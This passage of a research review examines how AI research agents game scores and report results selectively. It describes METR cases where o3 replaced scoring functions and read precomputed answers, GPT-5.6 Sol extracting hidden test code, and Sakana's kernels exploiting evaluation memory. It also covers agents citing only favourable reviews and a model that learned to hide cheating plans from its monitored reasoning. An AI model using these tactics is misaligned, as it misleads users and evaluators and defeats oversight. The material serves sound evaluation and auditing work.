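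That percentage deserves less weight than the gap itself. It is based on 34 agent reports that passed a methodological review and on 42 human teams, and the two gaps do not measure quite the same thing. Miao and colleagues classed a human team as anti-immigration if it had strongly believed beforehand that immigration weakens support for welfare, but people who favour immigration can believe that too.

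The agents differed from the human teams much more in statistical significance than in the size of their estimates. A z-statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, and values above about 2 or below about -2 count as significant. The two groups of human teams differed by 0.6 in their average z-statistic. For the agents, Miao and colleagues give a difference of 5.7 in the text, but Gunsilius and colleagues measured the plotted points in a supplementary figure and got 4.2. Even 4.2 is seven times the difference between the human groups. Part of the reason may be that an agent that must run a hundred models has many more significant results to choose from than a team that runs a handful.

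The same pattern appeared with three other questions. Agents told that coffee is healthy found more benefit in it than agents told the opposite. Agents told that social media harms teenagers, or that gut bacteria are linked to body weight, reported larger effects than sceptical agents did. A similar gap appeared on the immigration data with OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.4, and when the researchers told every agent in advance which measures of immigration and welfare support to use.

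To test whether agents would disagree even when there was no real effect, the researchers shuffled the immigration figures among the countries and survey years. In the resulting null data, any association between immigration and attitudes is accidental. The gap fell from 2.0 to 0.8 percentage points, but the remaining gap was far too consistent to be due to chance. Analytic choices alone can therefore produce opposite conclusions. Shuffling still removed three-fifths of the gap, probably because agents have more to choose from in the real data, where some measures of immigration give systematically different answers from others. In the shuffled data, the answers differ only by chance.

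### How the gap opened

The agents logged all their models, so Miao and colleagues could see when the two groups' results diverged. In the first round, the pro- and anti-immigration agents obtained nearly identical results on average. The gap then widened round by round through the tenth, as each agent used its findings to decide what to try next, and widened again when the agents chose which model to report. The researchers attribute the first increase to exploration and the second to selection, and both contributed substantially on all four questions.

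Much of the agents' exploration involved varying the measure of immigration. Some variables in the data record the stock of immigrants (the share of residents born abroad), and others record the flow (net arrivals per year). Models using the stock mostly gave negative estimates, while those using the flow tended to give positive ones. The odds of using flow measures were 2.2 times as high for pro-immigration agents as for anti-immigration agents. Both measures are reasonable, so a reader who saw only the final model would find nothing wrong with either choice.

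The agents' notes show how this can happen without any stated wish to mislead. Two agents with opposite personas both ran a basic regression and got small negative estimates. The anti-immigration agent recorded them as a consistent finding. The pro-immigration agent wrote that the approach "likely suffers from cross-country confounds", meaning other differences between countries that could produce the same pattern, and planned to compare each country only with itself over time. That is a sensible objection, and many referees would raise it. The trouble is that an agent pleased with the first result had no reason to think of it. (The remedy was not even a reliable one for the pro-immigration side, since across all the agents' models such comparisons within countries leaned slightly negative.)

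The agents chose each new batch of models after seeing the results of the last, so results guided the search as well as the final pick. The word "exploration" may obscure this. The prompt also encouraged it more than the phrase "no instruction to hack" suggests. Every round began with the words "Recall your perspective on this research question", and the agents had to keep varying their models even if they saw no need to. Their personas included an instruction to trust their own judgment about which findings were most credible.

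These features could explain why a stated belief had a large effect here but little effect in the experiment by Bertran and colleagues. An agent that believes a hypothesis but runs only a few models has little chance to act on its belief. The first round showed almost no gap, which fits this explanation, although that gap was measured on the average of ten models rather than on the one an agent would have picked to report.

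### The same personas on newer models

Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the persona experiment with the original prompts, after rebuilding the data file from the original surveys. They found that the file Miao and colleagues had released assigned some respondents to the wrong country and put the wrong survey questions in some outcome columns.

The result held up with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model used in the original experiment. Of the reports that passed review, 13 of 18 from anti-immigration agents gave a significant negative effect, and 9 of 19 from pro-immigration agents gave a significant positive one. The two groups' average z-statistics differed by 4.5. The faulty file gave similar results, so the error probably arose when the file was prepared for release, and it does not undermine the original finding.

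The effect disappeared with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna. No agent running on these newer models reported a significant result in the direction of its persona. Average z-statistics differed by 0.4 for Sonnet 5.5 and 0.2 for GPT-6-Luna, both in the opposite direction to the personas. These agents also had to run a hundred statistical models and recall their perspective ten times, so a long search with reminders does not produce the gap unless the persona also influences the language model's choices.

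A second test supported the same conclusion. In the run for a pro-immigration think tank, GPT-6-Luna led with falling support for help for the unemployed. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the request 20 times, and the agent produced the same main analysis in 13 runs. When they changed one sentence so that the client wanted less immigration, it produced that analysis in 11 of 20 runs. The agent reported the finding about as often when it was unwelcome to the client as when it was welcome.

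GPT-6-Luna still selected its results in the think-tank run. The strength of the results affected which outcome it chose, although the client's politics did not.

### Compelling findings where there is nothing to find

The simulated trials of an employment programme that had no effect tested this kind of selection directly. The prompt gave the agent no belief or preferred direction. It stated that the team "needs one compelling, defensible finding to motivate its next study" and invited the agent to compare outcomes, dates and groups of participants. It also asked the agent to explain its choice and discuss how exploratory the finding was.

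The table below shows how often each model led with a significant finding and how those reports began. For the last two columns, Gunsilius and colleagues had GPT-6.1-Sol read the first 800 characters of each report with the statistics hidden. A general remark that the finding was exploratory did not count as a reason for doubt.

| Model | Usable reports | Reports that led with a significant finding | Of these, opening gave no concrete reason for doubt | Of these, opening said that the finding fails, for example after correction |
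|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 99 | 97 (98%) | 85% | 1% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 100 | 88 (88%) | 70% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 100 | 74 (74%) | 31% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97 | 52 (54%) | 35% | 54% |

The third column gives the false-positive rates that Gunsilius and colleagues emphasise, which are startlingly high. They include reports that open with a warning that the finding does not survive correction, and such reports will mislead few readers. If we count only the reports that led with a false finding and gave no concrete reason for doubt at the start, the rates are about 83% for GPT-6-Luna, 62% for GPT-6.1-Sol, 23% for Sonnet 5.5 and 19% for Opus 5.5. The two Claude models look much better on this measure, but the two GPT models still look bad.

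The design also made the uncorrected p-value hard to avoid. Each agent had to save a program that reran only its chosen test, without repeating the search, and returned the p-value, so the result was bound to look like that of a single planned test. Three of the four models corrected nearly all of their significant findings for multiple testing somewhere in the report, typically for more than 300 tests, while GPT-6-Luna did so for 58%. However, the models seldom gave the corrected p-value in the opening paragraph. Even GPT-6.1-Sol, which did so most often, included it there in only a quarter of cases. Someone who read only that paragraph would usually have missed the correction, as would anyone who collected p-values from the saved programs.

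Because simulated data might bring out odd behaviour, Gunsilius and colleagues also gave GPT-6-Luna the data from three published experiments: a workplace wellness programme, a video about pensions and careers for working mothers, and a survey about ethical shopping. They shuffled the treatment labels in the first two and invented a treatment that nobody had received in the third. They renamed the variables and removed anything that could identify the studies, so that the agent could not rely on published results. The agent led with a significant effect in 99 of 102 datasets.

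The agent usually reported a real effect when there was one. In another version of the simulation, the programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points after a year, which also increased hours, earnings and enrolment in training. GPT-6-Luna reported a significant result in all 99 usable datasets. In 87 of them it led with an outcome that the programme had changed, and in the other 12 it led with one that the programme had not affected. When the employment effect was 9.6 points, it led with an unaffected outcome only once. The search was most harmful when the programme had little or no effect, and a user who asks for a finding can't know in advance whether that is the case.

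### Refusing one request and granting another

Claude Sonnet 5.5 is hard to classify as either honest or dishonest. In one experiment, it ignored its political persona. In the employment trials, it led with a false finding three times out of four, and in a third experiment it nearly always refused to do what the prompt asked.

That experiment used the minimum-wage data, which the economists David Card and Alan Krueger collected from 410 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and Pennsylvania. New Jersey raised its minimum wage in 1992 and Pennsylvania did not, so researchers can compare how employment changed in the two states. Gunsilius and colleagues asked agents to explore several defensible analyses, choose "the most statistically compelling finding" and lead the abstract with it. Nearly all the runs used random subsets of the restaurants.

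Sonnet 5.5 declined to lead with the most compelling finding in 97.1% of its runs, GPT-6-Luna in 3 of 3,000 and GPT-6.1-Sol in none. On the full data, Sonnet 5.5 explained that picking the smallest p-value "from about 30 looks would overstate the evidence", although it had still run those 30 or so analyses. It reported the same analysis in about nine runs out of ten, whether or not that analysis was significant in the subset.

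Familiarity with the data may partly explain these results. Sonnet 5.5 mentioned Card and Krueger's paper in 18.7% of its runs, and an agent that knows the classic analysis may repeat it. But when the researchers disguised the names, dates and units, the agent still declined in 97.9% of runs and showed no detectable preference for significant results. It still recognised the study sometimes, though less often, so the disguise did not fully rule out memory.

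A likelier reason is the wording. "Most statistically compelling" is close to asking for the smallest p-value, which textbooks warn against. "One compelling, defensible finding" sounds like an ordinary request from a colleague, so an agent is less likely to recall the warning. The tasks also differed in that the minimum-wage prompt specified the question, while the employment trial offered nine outcomes and many possible subgroups. A clean test would use the same data and change only the wording of the request.

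The persona experiment is different again because its agents were not asked for an impressive result. They were asked how immigration affects support for welfare, and "hardly at all" is a valid answer. A team that needs a compelling finding has no use for such an answer, so an agent trained to be helpful may search harder on the team's behalf, even if it has no opinion about employment programmes.

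GPT-6-Luna's choices in the minimum-wage experiment show that agents can select only partly for statistical significance. The agents could measure employment in several ways, such as counting all staff or counting part-timers as a fraction of a full-time job. Gunsilius and colleagues reran each agent's final model with the main alternatives to see which gave the smallest p-value. Agents chose each measure between 2 and 12.6 times as often when it gave the smallest p-value as when it did not. But they still chose full-time-equivalent staff without managers 39% of the time when another measure would have given a smaller p-value, so they seem to have also considered which measure was sensible.

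In a separate test, the researchers gave GPT-6-Luna a menu of 108 regressions on the immigration data. One set of instructions contained an explicit rule for selective reporting: report a named regression if the result was negative and significant, and otherwise report the most negative alternative. The agent followed the rule exactly in every run. Mechanically selecting from a menu may not have looked much like research, so the result does not show that the agent would do the same for someone who openly asked it to mislead readers.

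These differences explain why some experiments make agents look cautious and others do not. A researcher who tests for misconduct by openly asking for it may find that one model refuses and another complies. Neither response helps much in predicting what a model will do when a busy user asks for something interesting to put in a brief. That request is probably more common, and the user would see nothing improper in it.

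### Whether better models are easier to steer

Allen and Peterson argue that more capable models may be more open to this kind of influence. They distinguish what they call intelligence, the capacity to reach correct conclusions, from integrity, which means that only the evidence determines the conclusion. A model that knows many defensible methods has more ways to reach a desired answer. It may also be better at guessing which answer the user wants.

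One experiment simulated the prices of medical procedures at 50 hospitals, 18 of which went through a merger. The simulated effect of the mergers began with a delay and differed between groups, so an analyst could easily miss it. The experiment compared the conclusions that fourteen models reached under a neutral prompt with those they reached under prompts that hinted at a desired outcome. The models that were most often right under the neutral prompt were often the ones whose conclusions shifted most under the other prompts.

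The researchers knew the right answer in this design, so they could tell which analyses had moved away from it. This is an advantage over studies of human teams that disagree about immigration, where nobody can tell. The trade-off is less certain. A model that already gets the answer wrong under the neutral prompt has little accuracy left to lose, so weak models may look stable merely because they are consistently wrong. Fourteen models is also a small sample for establishing a general relation.

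In the employment trials, by contrast, Opus 5.5 led with a false finding less often than the weaker Sonnet 5.5, and GPT-6.1-Sol did so less often than the weaker GPT-6-Luna. The persona effect also disappeared in newer models. These results don't refute Allen and Peterson, who tested earlier models on a different task, but they make it hard to believe that susceptibility simply grows with capability.

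These results may not hold for newer models. According to Gunsilius and colleagues, a 2026 study by Queen and Zou found that most findings about language models disappear or shrink within 15 months of publication. The main result of the persona study, which Zou co-wrote, failed to carry over to newer models within the year. Bertran and colleagues tested even older models. The employment trials used the most recent models of the group, but their false-positive rates may become outdated just as fast, and the rates for newer models could be higher or lower.

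## What has been observed in agents' actual research work

In the experiments described so far, researchers set out to catch agents misbehaving, and the rates they found depend on the prompts they wrote and the errors they planted. Other evidence comes from people who gave agents research tasks for other reasons, often to test their capabilities, and found gaming or misleading reports when they read the code or logs.

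### Gaming on METR's research tasks

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes many runs in which agents got high scores on software and AI research tasks without solving the problem, even though METR had tested the tasks on people and agents to make them hard to cheat on. "Reward hacking" is another name for metric gaming.

Most of the examples involve o3, an OpenAI model. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip, and the scoring code compared the program's output with a correct answer. o3 wrote a program that found and returned the answer the scoring code had already computed. It also switched off the step that made the timer wait for the chip to finish. The result looked correct and almost infinitely fast. On a programming-contest task, o3 replaced the scoring function with one that always gave a perfect score.

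METR found gaming in 39 of 128 runs (30.4%) on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7%) on HCAST, a larger collection of software tasks. On one RE-Bench task, speeding up a script, the agent gamed the score in all 21 runs. METR suggests the agents cheated more on RE-Bench because they could see the whole scoring function there. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and the harness was different.

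On RE-Bench, METR's staff looked into suspiciously high scores, found gaming in three kinds of task, and then read every run of those three kinds, which came to 73 of the 128 runs. Many attempts at gaming fail, and the staff could have missed failed attempts in the other 55 runs because these would not have produced suspicious scores. On HCAST, scores cannot exceed 1, so a gamed score does not stand out. There, Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the outputs and the staff reviewed only what it flagged.

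The counts also depend on what METR classed as gaming. In some runs of the programming-contest task, o3 wrongly assumed it had access to the answers and wrote code to read them. METR counted these runs, though it was unsure whether looking for answers that do not exist is cheating. In two of the eight HCAST cases, the agent ignored a template in C and wrote its solution in Python.

Asking o3 not to cheat made little difference. On the script task, it planned to game the score in 80% of runs with the original prompt and in 80% with "Please do not cheat" added. The rate was 95% when METR asked for methods that the task's designer probably intended, and 70% when METR presented the work as part of Alzheimer's research. METR ran each prompt only 20 times, so even the gap between 95% and 70% could be due to chance. Separately, METR showed o3 one of its own plans and asked ten times whether it followed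 the user's intention. o3 answered "no" every time, so it is unlikely that o3 made that plan because it misunderstood the task.

### One model, three time horizons

METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half of the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure it for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests.

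METR had to decide how to count the runs with cheating, and the estimate depended heavily on that decision.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

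Suppose, for example, that a model attempts a 12-hour task ten times, with three honest successes, four honest failures and three runs in which it cheats. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 43% if those runs are excluded, and 60% if cheating counts as success. The model's horizon is therefore below 12 hours under the first two rules and above 12 hours under the third. If the model cheats mostly on long tasks, the choice of rule most affects the tasks that determine the horizon.

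Each of the three rules can skew the results. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, which is probably too harsh for some runs. Leaving the runs out assumes that they would have succeeded about as often as the others, which is too generous if the model cheats mainly when it is stuck. This rule also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. Counting cheating as success measures how often the model gets past the scoring code, which is no use to someone who wants the task done.

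The rule also affects how Sol compares with other models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. The tasks take people between a few minutes and a day, so the higher estimates extrapolate far beyond what METR tested.

METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the general trend that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says its conclusions did not change as a result. The case shows auditors that any average over an agent's runs depends on which runs count as valid, so the report should give the rule for deciding this and the number of runs it affected.

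### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Japanese start-up Sakana AI announced an agent system that wrote CUDA kernels. These are small programs that each carry out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on an Nvidia graphics chip. Import AI (2025) quotes the company's claim that the kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as the usual ones in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library.

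Users on X tested the kernels and did not get the claimed speedups. One measured a threefold slowdown, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*, and a researcher at OpenAI traced the problem to a bug in the code. Sakana then acknowledged that its system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let it avoid the correctness check in some cases. In the statement, quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, the company apologised and promised to revise its paper and results.

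Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists a similar trick among the common ways of gaming such tests. The agent submits a kernel that does nothing, and the scoring code reads the output from memory it has used before. If that memory still holds the correct answer, the empty kernel passes, and its measured time is very short because it does no work.

This is a case report, and Sakana's statement did not say how many kernels were affected. The problem came to light because Sakana had published its kernels, so outsiders could run them, and a hundredfold speed-up was surprising enough to make them try. Sakana AI's technical paper gives a median speed-up of only 1.52 times for the 186 tasks, out of 250, that the system had improved. Fewer people might have checked if the announcement had led with that figure.

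### Two open-ended research projects

An open-ended research question has no scoring code to tamper with, so misleading results are harder to recognise. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) asked the researchers who wrote two unpublished machine-learning papers for their main research questions, then gave the questions to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and a $3,000 budget for each. The researchers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would for a conference.

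The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. One reviewer wrote that the results "seem clearly a result of post hoc choices", according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. This is an expert's impression from reading the paper and does not establish that the agent chose its analyses based on their results.

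In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the researchers spent over a hundred hours checking the agents' logs and found mostly poor judgment. The agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within a day, often after testing them on low-quality or synthetic data. When AI review tools criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats to the existing findings and carried on.

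The behavior closest to selective reporting involved reviews of the agents' drafts. The agents could consult several AI tools, which gave conflicting assessments. One recommended accepting early drafts, while an agent's self-review of one paper never recommended acceptance in ten rounds. According to R&D World, the agents gave too much weight to the more favorable tool and cited it in their final reports. A user who read only those reports could have overestimated the papers' quality.

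The study describes two projects in detail, but two are too few to estimate how common its findings are. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question.

InnovationEval, a 2026 evaluation by Owen, found a clearer case of selection. According to *Beyond fabrication* (2026), the agents trained almost identical models many times, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned this only in passing or not at all. Their logs showed that they were aware of the practice. When Owen removed the selection that went beyond the task's rules, little of the claimed improvement remained. Repeated training runs differ partly by luck, so this is the best-of-100 problem from the arithmetic on test scores, and it arose without anyone asking the agents to demonstrate it.

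Smaller case reports describe agents claiming success too readily. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) reports four attempts to have agents produce a machine-learning paper from start to finish, three of which failed. Its list of recurring faults includes "overexcitement that declares success despite obvious failures". The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) cites a test in which an agent claimed success on all eight of its tasks although none had passed verification. Such a claim is easy to expose by checking for the promised result, but a user who has handed over the whole project may not check.

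### What 936 agents published

The 936-agent project mentioned earlier for its public corrections produced far more material. The agents belonged to 35 laboratories and worked from 19 August to 12 November 2026 on alphaXiv, a platform for discussing research papers. People chose the broad topics and budgets, and the agents chose the hypotheses and analyses. Each of the 936 studies came with code and data, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026).

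The agents often criticised one another's work, but this was not enough to make the work reliable. Times Higher Education reports that when the evaluation relied only on a manuscript's text, agents frequently overstated null findings and overlooked errors in the code. A null finding is a failure to detect an effect, so an experiment too small to detect a moderate effect can support "we found no difference" but not "there is no difference". Overstating a null finding is the opposite of p-hacking, and an auditor who looks only for suspiciously significant results would miss it.

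One laboratory founded a journal in the final week, with agents as authors, editors and reviewers. The reviewers ran the code on the original data and caught flaws that reviewers who read only the text had missed. *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* (2026), from the Vietnamese news agency TTXVN, reports that checking important criticisms by running the code and comparing the data reversed the main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases. It doesn't specify whether these were the papers' conclusions or the reviewers', so either about half of the challenged papers were wrong or about half of the challenges were. Either way, reading alone was a poor guide to which results to trust. The proportion can't be applied to all 936 studies, because the 156 cases had drawn serious criticism.

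The project's organisers also compared 202 of the agents' papers with recent human ones. Two AI judges, who did not know which were which, gave the agents' papers higher average scores out of 10 for experimental rigour (9.02 against 7.00) and for how well the claims matched the evidence (9.32 against 7.23). The human papers scored slightly higher for novelty and significance. The agents' scores for rigour and evidence are surprisingly high given the errors in the code. If the judges mainly assessed how the papers were written, they would have missed the same errors as the text-only reviewers.

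The agents' willingness to correct themselves is better documented. One agent publicly retracted its main claim and explained that such a thing "should not sit unshared". Agents in some groups reported negative findings as often as positive ones. But public corrections show only the errors that somebody noticed. The laboratories also self-reported how much humans were involved, so it is uncertain how much of this behaviour came from the agents alone.

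### Accurate numbers and a misleading abstract

*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes five studies in which agents chose both the question and the method. A reviewer reran the code for all five first drafts and reproduced the reported numbers, but in one case this would not have been enough to detect the problem.

In one of the five, the agent tested whether embeddings (lists of numbers that a neural network uses to represent its inputs) improved its predictions. It had planned two controls, one with shuffled embeddings and one with different random seeds. Both changed the result as much as the real embeddings did, so there was no good reason to credit the embeddings. Before seeing the results, the agent had written a rule for qualifying the claim in that case, but it did not apply the rule in the abstract, which presented the improvement as a finding.

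The reviewer pointed this out, and the agent changed its conclusion to say it had not established that the embeddings caused any improvement. Across the five studies, the agents accepted 29 of the reviewer's 40 findings in full and the other 11 in part. The problem was therefore easy to fix once someone compared the abstract with the controls and the plan.

*When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) reports a similar check of ten assessments that AI agents made of published research. For each assessment, another agent worked through the code and claims again. The reviewers recorded 5 findings serious enough to block the work and 41 major ones. They checked every assessment, which is rare in this literature, but they were also AI agents, and the total includes both fabricated and mistaken output.

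Checking can also keep a false claim out of the report. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes an agent that tried to improve on a mathematical record, which it took to be 215. An audit step found that the agent's apparent improvement had rediscovered a result that was already public. The error came from starting with an outdated record, not from gaming, but without the audit the agent would have announced a discovery.

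### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to find training methods and data that would reduce ten faults in AI models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), while preserving the models' general abilities. Public benchmarks measured each fault, and the agents could test a method, look at the scores and try again.

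To check for benchmark overfitting, the researchers also tested the best methods on benchmarks they had withheld from the agents. According to Anthropic, the methods still worked on those benchmarks and on models up to 4.7 times larger than those the agents had used. The methods also worked on Petri, a program that tests a model in long simulated conversations with a hostile user.

These checks matter more than the main comparison, in which the agents closed 85% of the safety gap on deception and human researchers closed 20%. Gains from overfitting would have shrunk on the withheld benchmarks, no matter how many methods the agents had tried. This holds only if the researchers picked the best methods by target score before looking at the withheld scores.

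New benchmarks are weaker protection against gaming, because two benchmarks can share a flaw. For example, a model might learn to behave well only on questions that look like a safety test, and it would then do well on most safety benchmarks. Petri's conversations look less like standard test questions, so its results make this explanation less likely. They do not rule it out, because a model might still recognise Petri as a test.

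### Formulaic papers from a health survey

If agents were already producing many journal papers with selectively reported results, the published literature might show it. The most striking numbers come from papers that use the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), which interviews and examines about 10,000 people in the United States in each two-year round. The data are free to download, and the latest round has over 700 variables.

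*Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries* (Suchak, Aliu and colleagues, 2025) found 341 NHANES papers published since January 2014 that linked a single factor to a single health condition. About four a year appeared up to 2021, followed by 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 up to 9 October, when the search period ended.

To see how many findings might be flukes, the researchers took the 28 papers on depression and treated them as one large study with 28 tests. They used the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the findings that remain. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and multiplies each by the number of tests and by a constant that allows for correlation, then divides by the rank. For 28 tests the constant is 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/28, or about 3.93. Two papers had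 a p-value of 0.008 and shared 14th and 15th place, so their corrected value was

0.008 × 28 × 3.93 ÷ 15 ≈ 0.059,

which is no longer significant. Only 13 of the 28 findings survived. The true position may be worse, because the correction counts only published findings. Researchers presumably tested other factors, found nothing and did not publish, and nobody knows how often.

Some papers also used only part of the data. Of 14 papers on one measure of inflammation, 10 left out years that were available. Two of them linked the measure to diabetes, one using data from 2003 to 2018 and the other from 2017 to 2020, although data existed for 1999 to 2020. An unexplained choice of years is a reason to ask questions, but it does not show that the researchers picked the years to get a particular result.

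None of this proves that agents, or AI of any kind, caused the increase. Suchak and colleagues selected papers by words in the title and then by study design, and did not test whether anyone had used AI to produce them. Agents also came into wide use only in 2025, after the search period had ended. The count had already risen about eightfold in 2022, and ChatGPT did not appear until the end of November that year. Chatbots may well have helped later authors write code and text.

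Other causes are also plausible. Free software packages make it easy to download and analyse the data, and a published paper can serve as a template for the next. Of the 316 papers from 2021 on, 292 had a main author who worked in China, where incentives to publish may differ. The researchers also worry about paper mills, businesses that sell manuscripts to people who need publications, but don't attribute any particular paper to one.

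A follow-up, *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, counted NHANES papers that studied the same factor and condition as another paper. The count rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers only doubled. Growth in the use of the survey therefore can't explain the rise, but the comparison doesn't show whether AI, templates or paper mills caused it.

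The depression papers also show a limit of auditing one project at a time. If 28 teams each test one factor and publish only when the result is significant, the log behind each published paper may contain no sign of selective reporting. The selection happens between projects, so an auditor would also need to know about the unpublished ones.

### Why the known cases do not give a rate

METR's figures of 30.4% and 0.7% are both for o3. Combined, they give 47 cases in 1,215 runs, or 3.9%, but a different mix of tasks would change that average. To estimate a rate for ordinary research, someone would have to take a random sample of ordinary projects with logs and check each one, and no such study seems to exist. Anthropic's analysis of 207,000 research sessions comes closest in scale, but it classified what people used Claude for and did not check whether they or the agent had selected the results.

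The known cases are also unlikely to be typical. People investigated the CUDA kernels because the claimed speed-ups were extraordinary, and the 936 agents were working in public. If an economist's agent tried forty regressions on a private computer without disclosing them, none of these sources would include it.

The known cases also don't show how much gaming people missed. METR compared its two detection methods on RE-Bench runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The AI monitor found four cases, and the search for high scores found three, including two of the monitor's four. If the search also caught half of all cases, there were about six in total. The two methods together found five, so they would have missed about one.

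Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, but the method assumes that being caught once does not affect the chance of being caught again. That assumption is doubtful here because subtle gaming that produces an ordinary score may well escape both detection methods, in which case the true number could be much higher than the estimate. With only five known cases, the estimate would be rough even if the assumption held. METR warned that its counts may be significant underestimates.

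A fall in detected cases would be hard to interpret. In its 2026 evaluation, METR found it reassuring that Sol's misconduct was fairly overt, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch worse behaviour. METR wrote that it could become more concerned if later models showed much less misconduct, since they might have learned to evade detection.

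## How agents' incentives differ from human researchers'

Human researchers who report selectively usually have something to gain, such as a publication, and something to lose if colleagues find out. Research agents have no careers but also game scores and report results selectively, so their incentives must have another source. Auditors need to identify that source because much of what keeps human research honest depends on researchers fearing the consequences of getting caught or finding another analysis too much work.

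### What pushes and restrains people

Allen and Peterson write that career pressure, commitment to a theory and publication bias (journals' preference for significant results) lead analysts to steer towards a desired result, sometimes without noticing. Even an analyst with nothing at stake tends to read ambiguous results as support for the hypothesis they started with.

In a survey published in 2012, Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked more than 2,000 psychologists at US universities about such practices. They promised some respondents a larger donation to charity for more truthful answers. They judged truthfulness with a scoring rule that favours answers that are more common than respondents predict.

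| Practice admitted at least once | Without the incentive | With the incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Left out some of a study's outcome measures | 63.4% | 66.5% |
| Checked for significance, then decided whether to collect more data | 55.9% | 58.0% |
| Reported only the studies that "worked" | 45.8% | 50.0% |
| Falsified data | 0.6% | 1.7% |

These figures do not show how often psychologists did these things, because someone who did one of them once in a thirty-year career counts as much as someone who does it in every paper. Klaus Fiedler and Norbert Schwarz made this objection in 2016 and got much lower figures when they asked about frequency. The survey is more informative about conscience, which seems to restrain fabrication much more than selective reporting. Most people who admitted leaving out outcome measures considered it defensible, while most who admitted falsifying data did not.

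Sanctions follow a similar pattern, with exceptions. In 2016 Brian Wansink, a food researcher at Cornell University, wrote a blog post praising a visiting doctoral student who had reanalysed data from a failed study of an Italian buffet until it yielded several papers. A postdoctoral researcher had turned down the same data. Critics then found about 150 inconsistencies in four of the papers. In 2018 Cornell found that Wansink had committed misconduct, including misreporting data and using problematic statistical techniques, and he resigned.

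The effort p-hacking takes is a less obvious restraint. *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?* (2026) models a researcher who can turn an insignificant estimate into a significant one, with effort that depends on how far the estimate and its standard error have to move. If the effort rises with the distance, the researcher will make near misses significant and leave results far from significance alone. If searching took less effort, the researcher could make more of those distant results significant too.

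### How poor methods can spread without intent

In *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (2016), Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath showed that research methods can deteriorate even if nobody cheats. They simulated 100 laboratories, each with a power W (the probability of detecting a true effect) and an effort e between 1 and 100. A laboratory's false-positive rate is

W ÷ [1 + (1 − W)e].

At the starting values of W = 0.8 and e = 75, the rate is 5%. Lowering effort to its minimum of 1 raises the rate to 67%. Effort also slows a laboratory down. It completes a study in about 62% of rounds at the starting values but in every round at minimum effort.

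If one hypothesis in ten is true, as in the simulation, the careful laboratory gets about 0.08 positive results per round, and 36% of them are false. The careless one gets 0.68, nearly nine times as many, and 88% of them are false. If journals mainly publish positive results, the careless laboratory has the longer publication list.

In each round of the simulation, an old laboratory closes and a successful one founds a new laboratory that copies its methods with small random changes. Over many rounds, effort falls and the share of false findings rises. Replicating other laboratories' studies slows the decline but does not stop it. The model shows only that this can happen, and it leaves out researchers who judge one another by anything other than their publication record.

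Simulated laboratories with productive methods leave more copies, but none of the laboratories plan or respond to rewards. Several of the pressures on agents work the same way, so "selection" often describes them better than "incentive", which ordinarily means a consequence that someone can foresee and act on.

### Reward during training

Developers train a language model on text and then, often, by reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the model scores well by cheating, training makes cheating more likely too.

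Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that a reasoning model they were training on coding tasks learned to make a program exit early, before all the tests had run, and still get credit for passing. The model used this trick in more and more of its solutions until the researchers fixed the scoring code. In another experiment, they also penalised the model when its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. With enough of this training, the model still cheated but no longer wrote about it, so the penalty had mainly removed the evidence.

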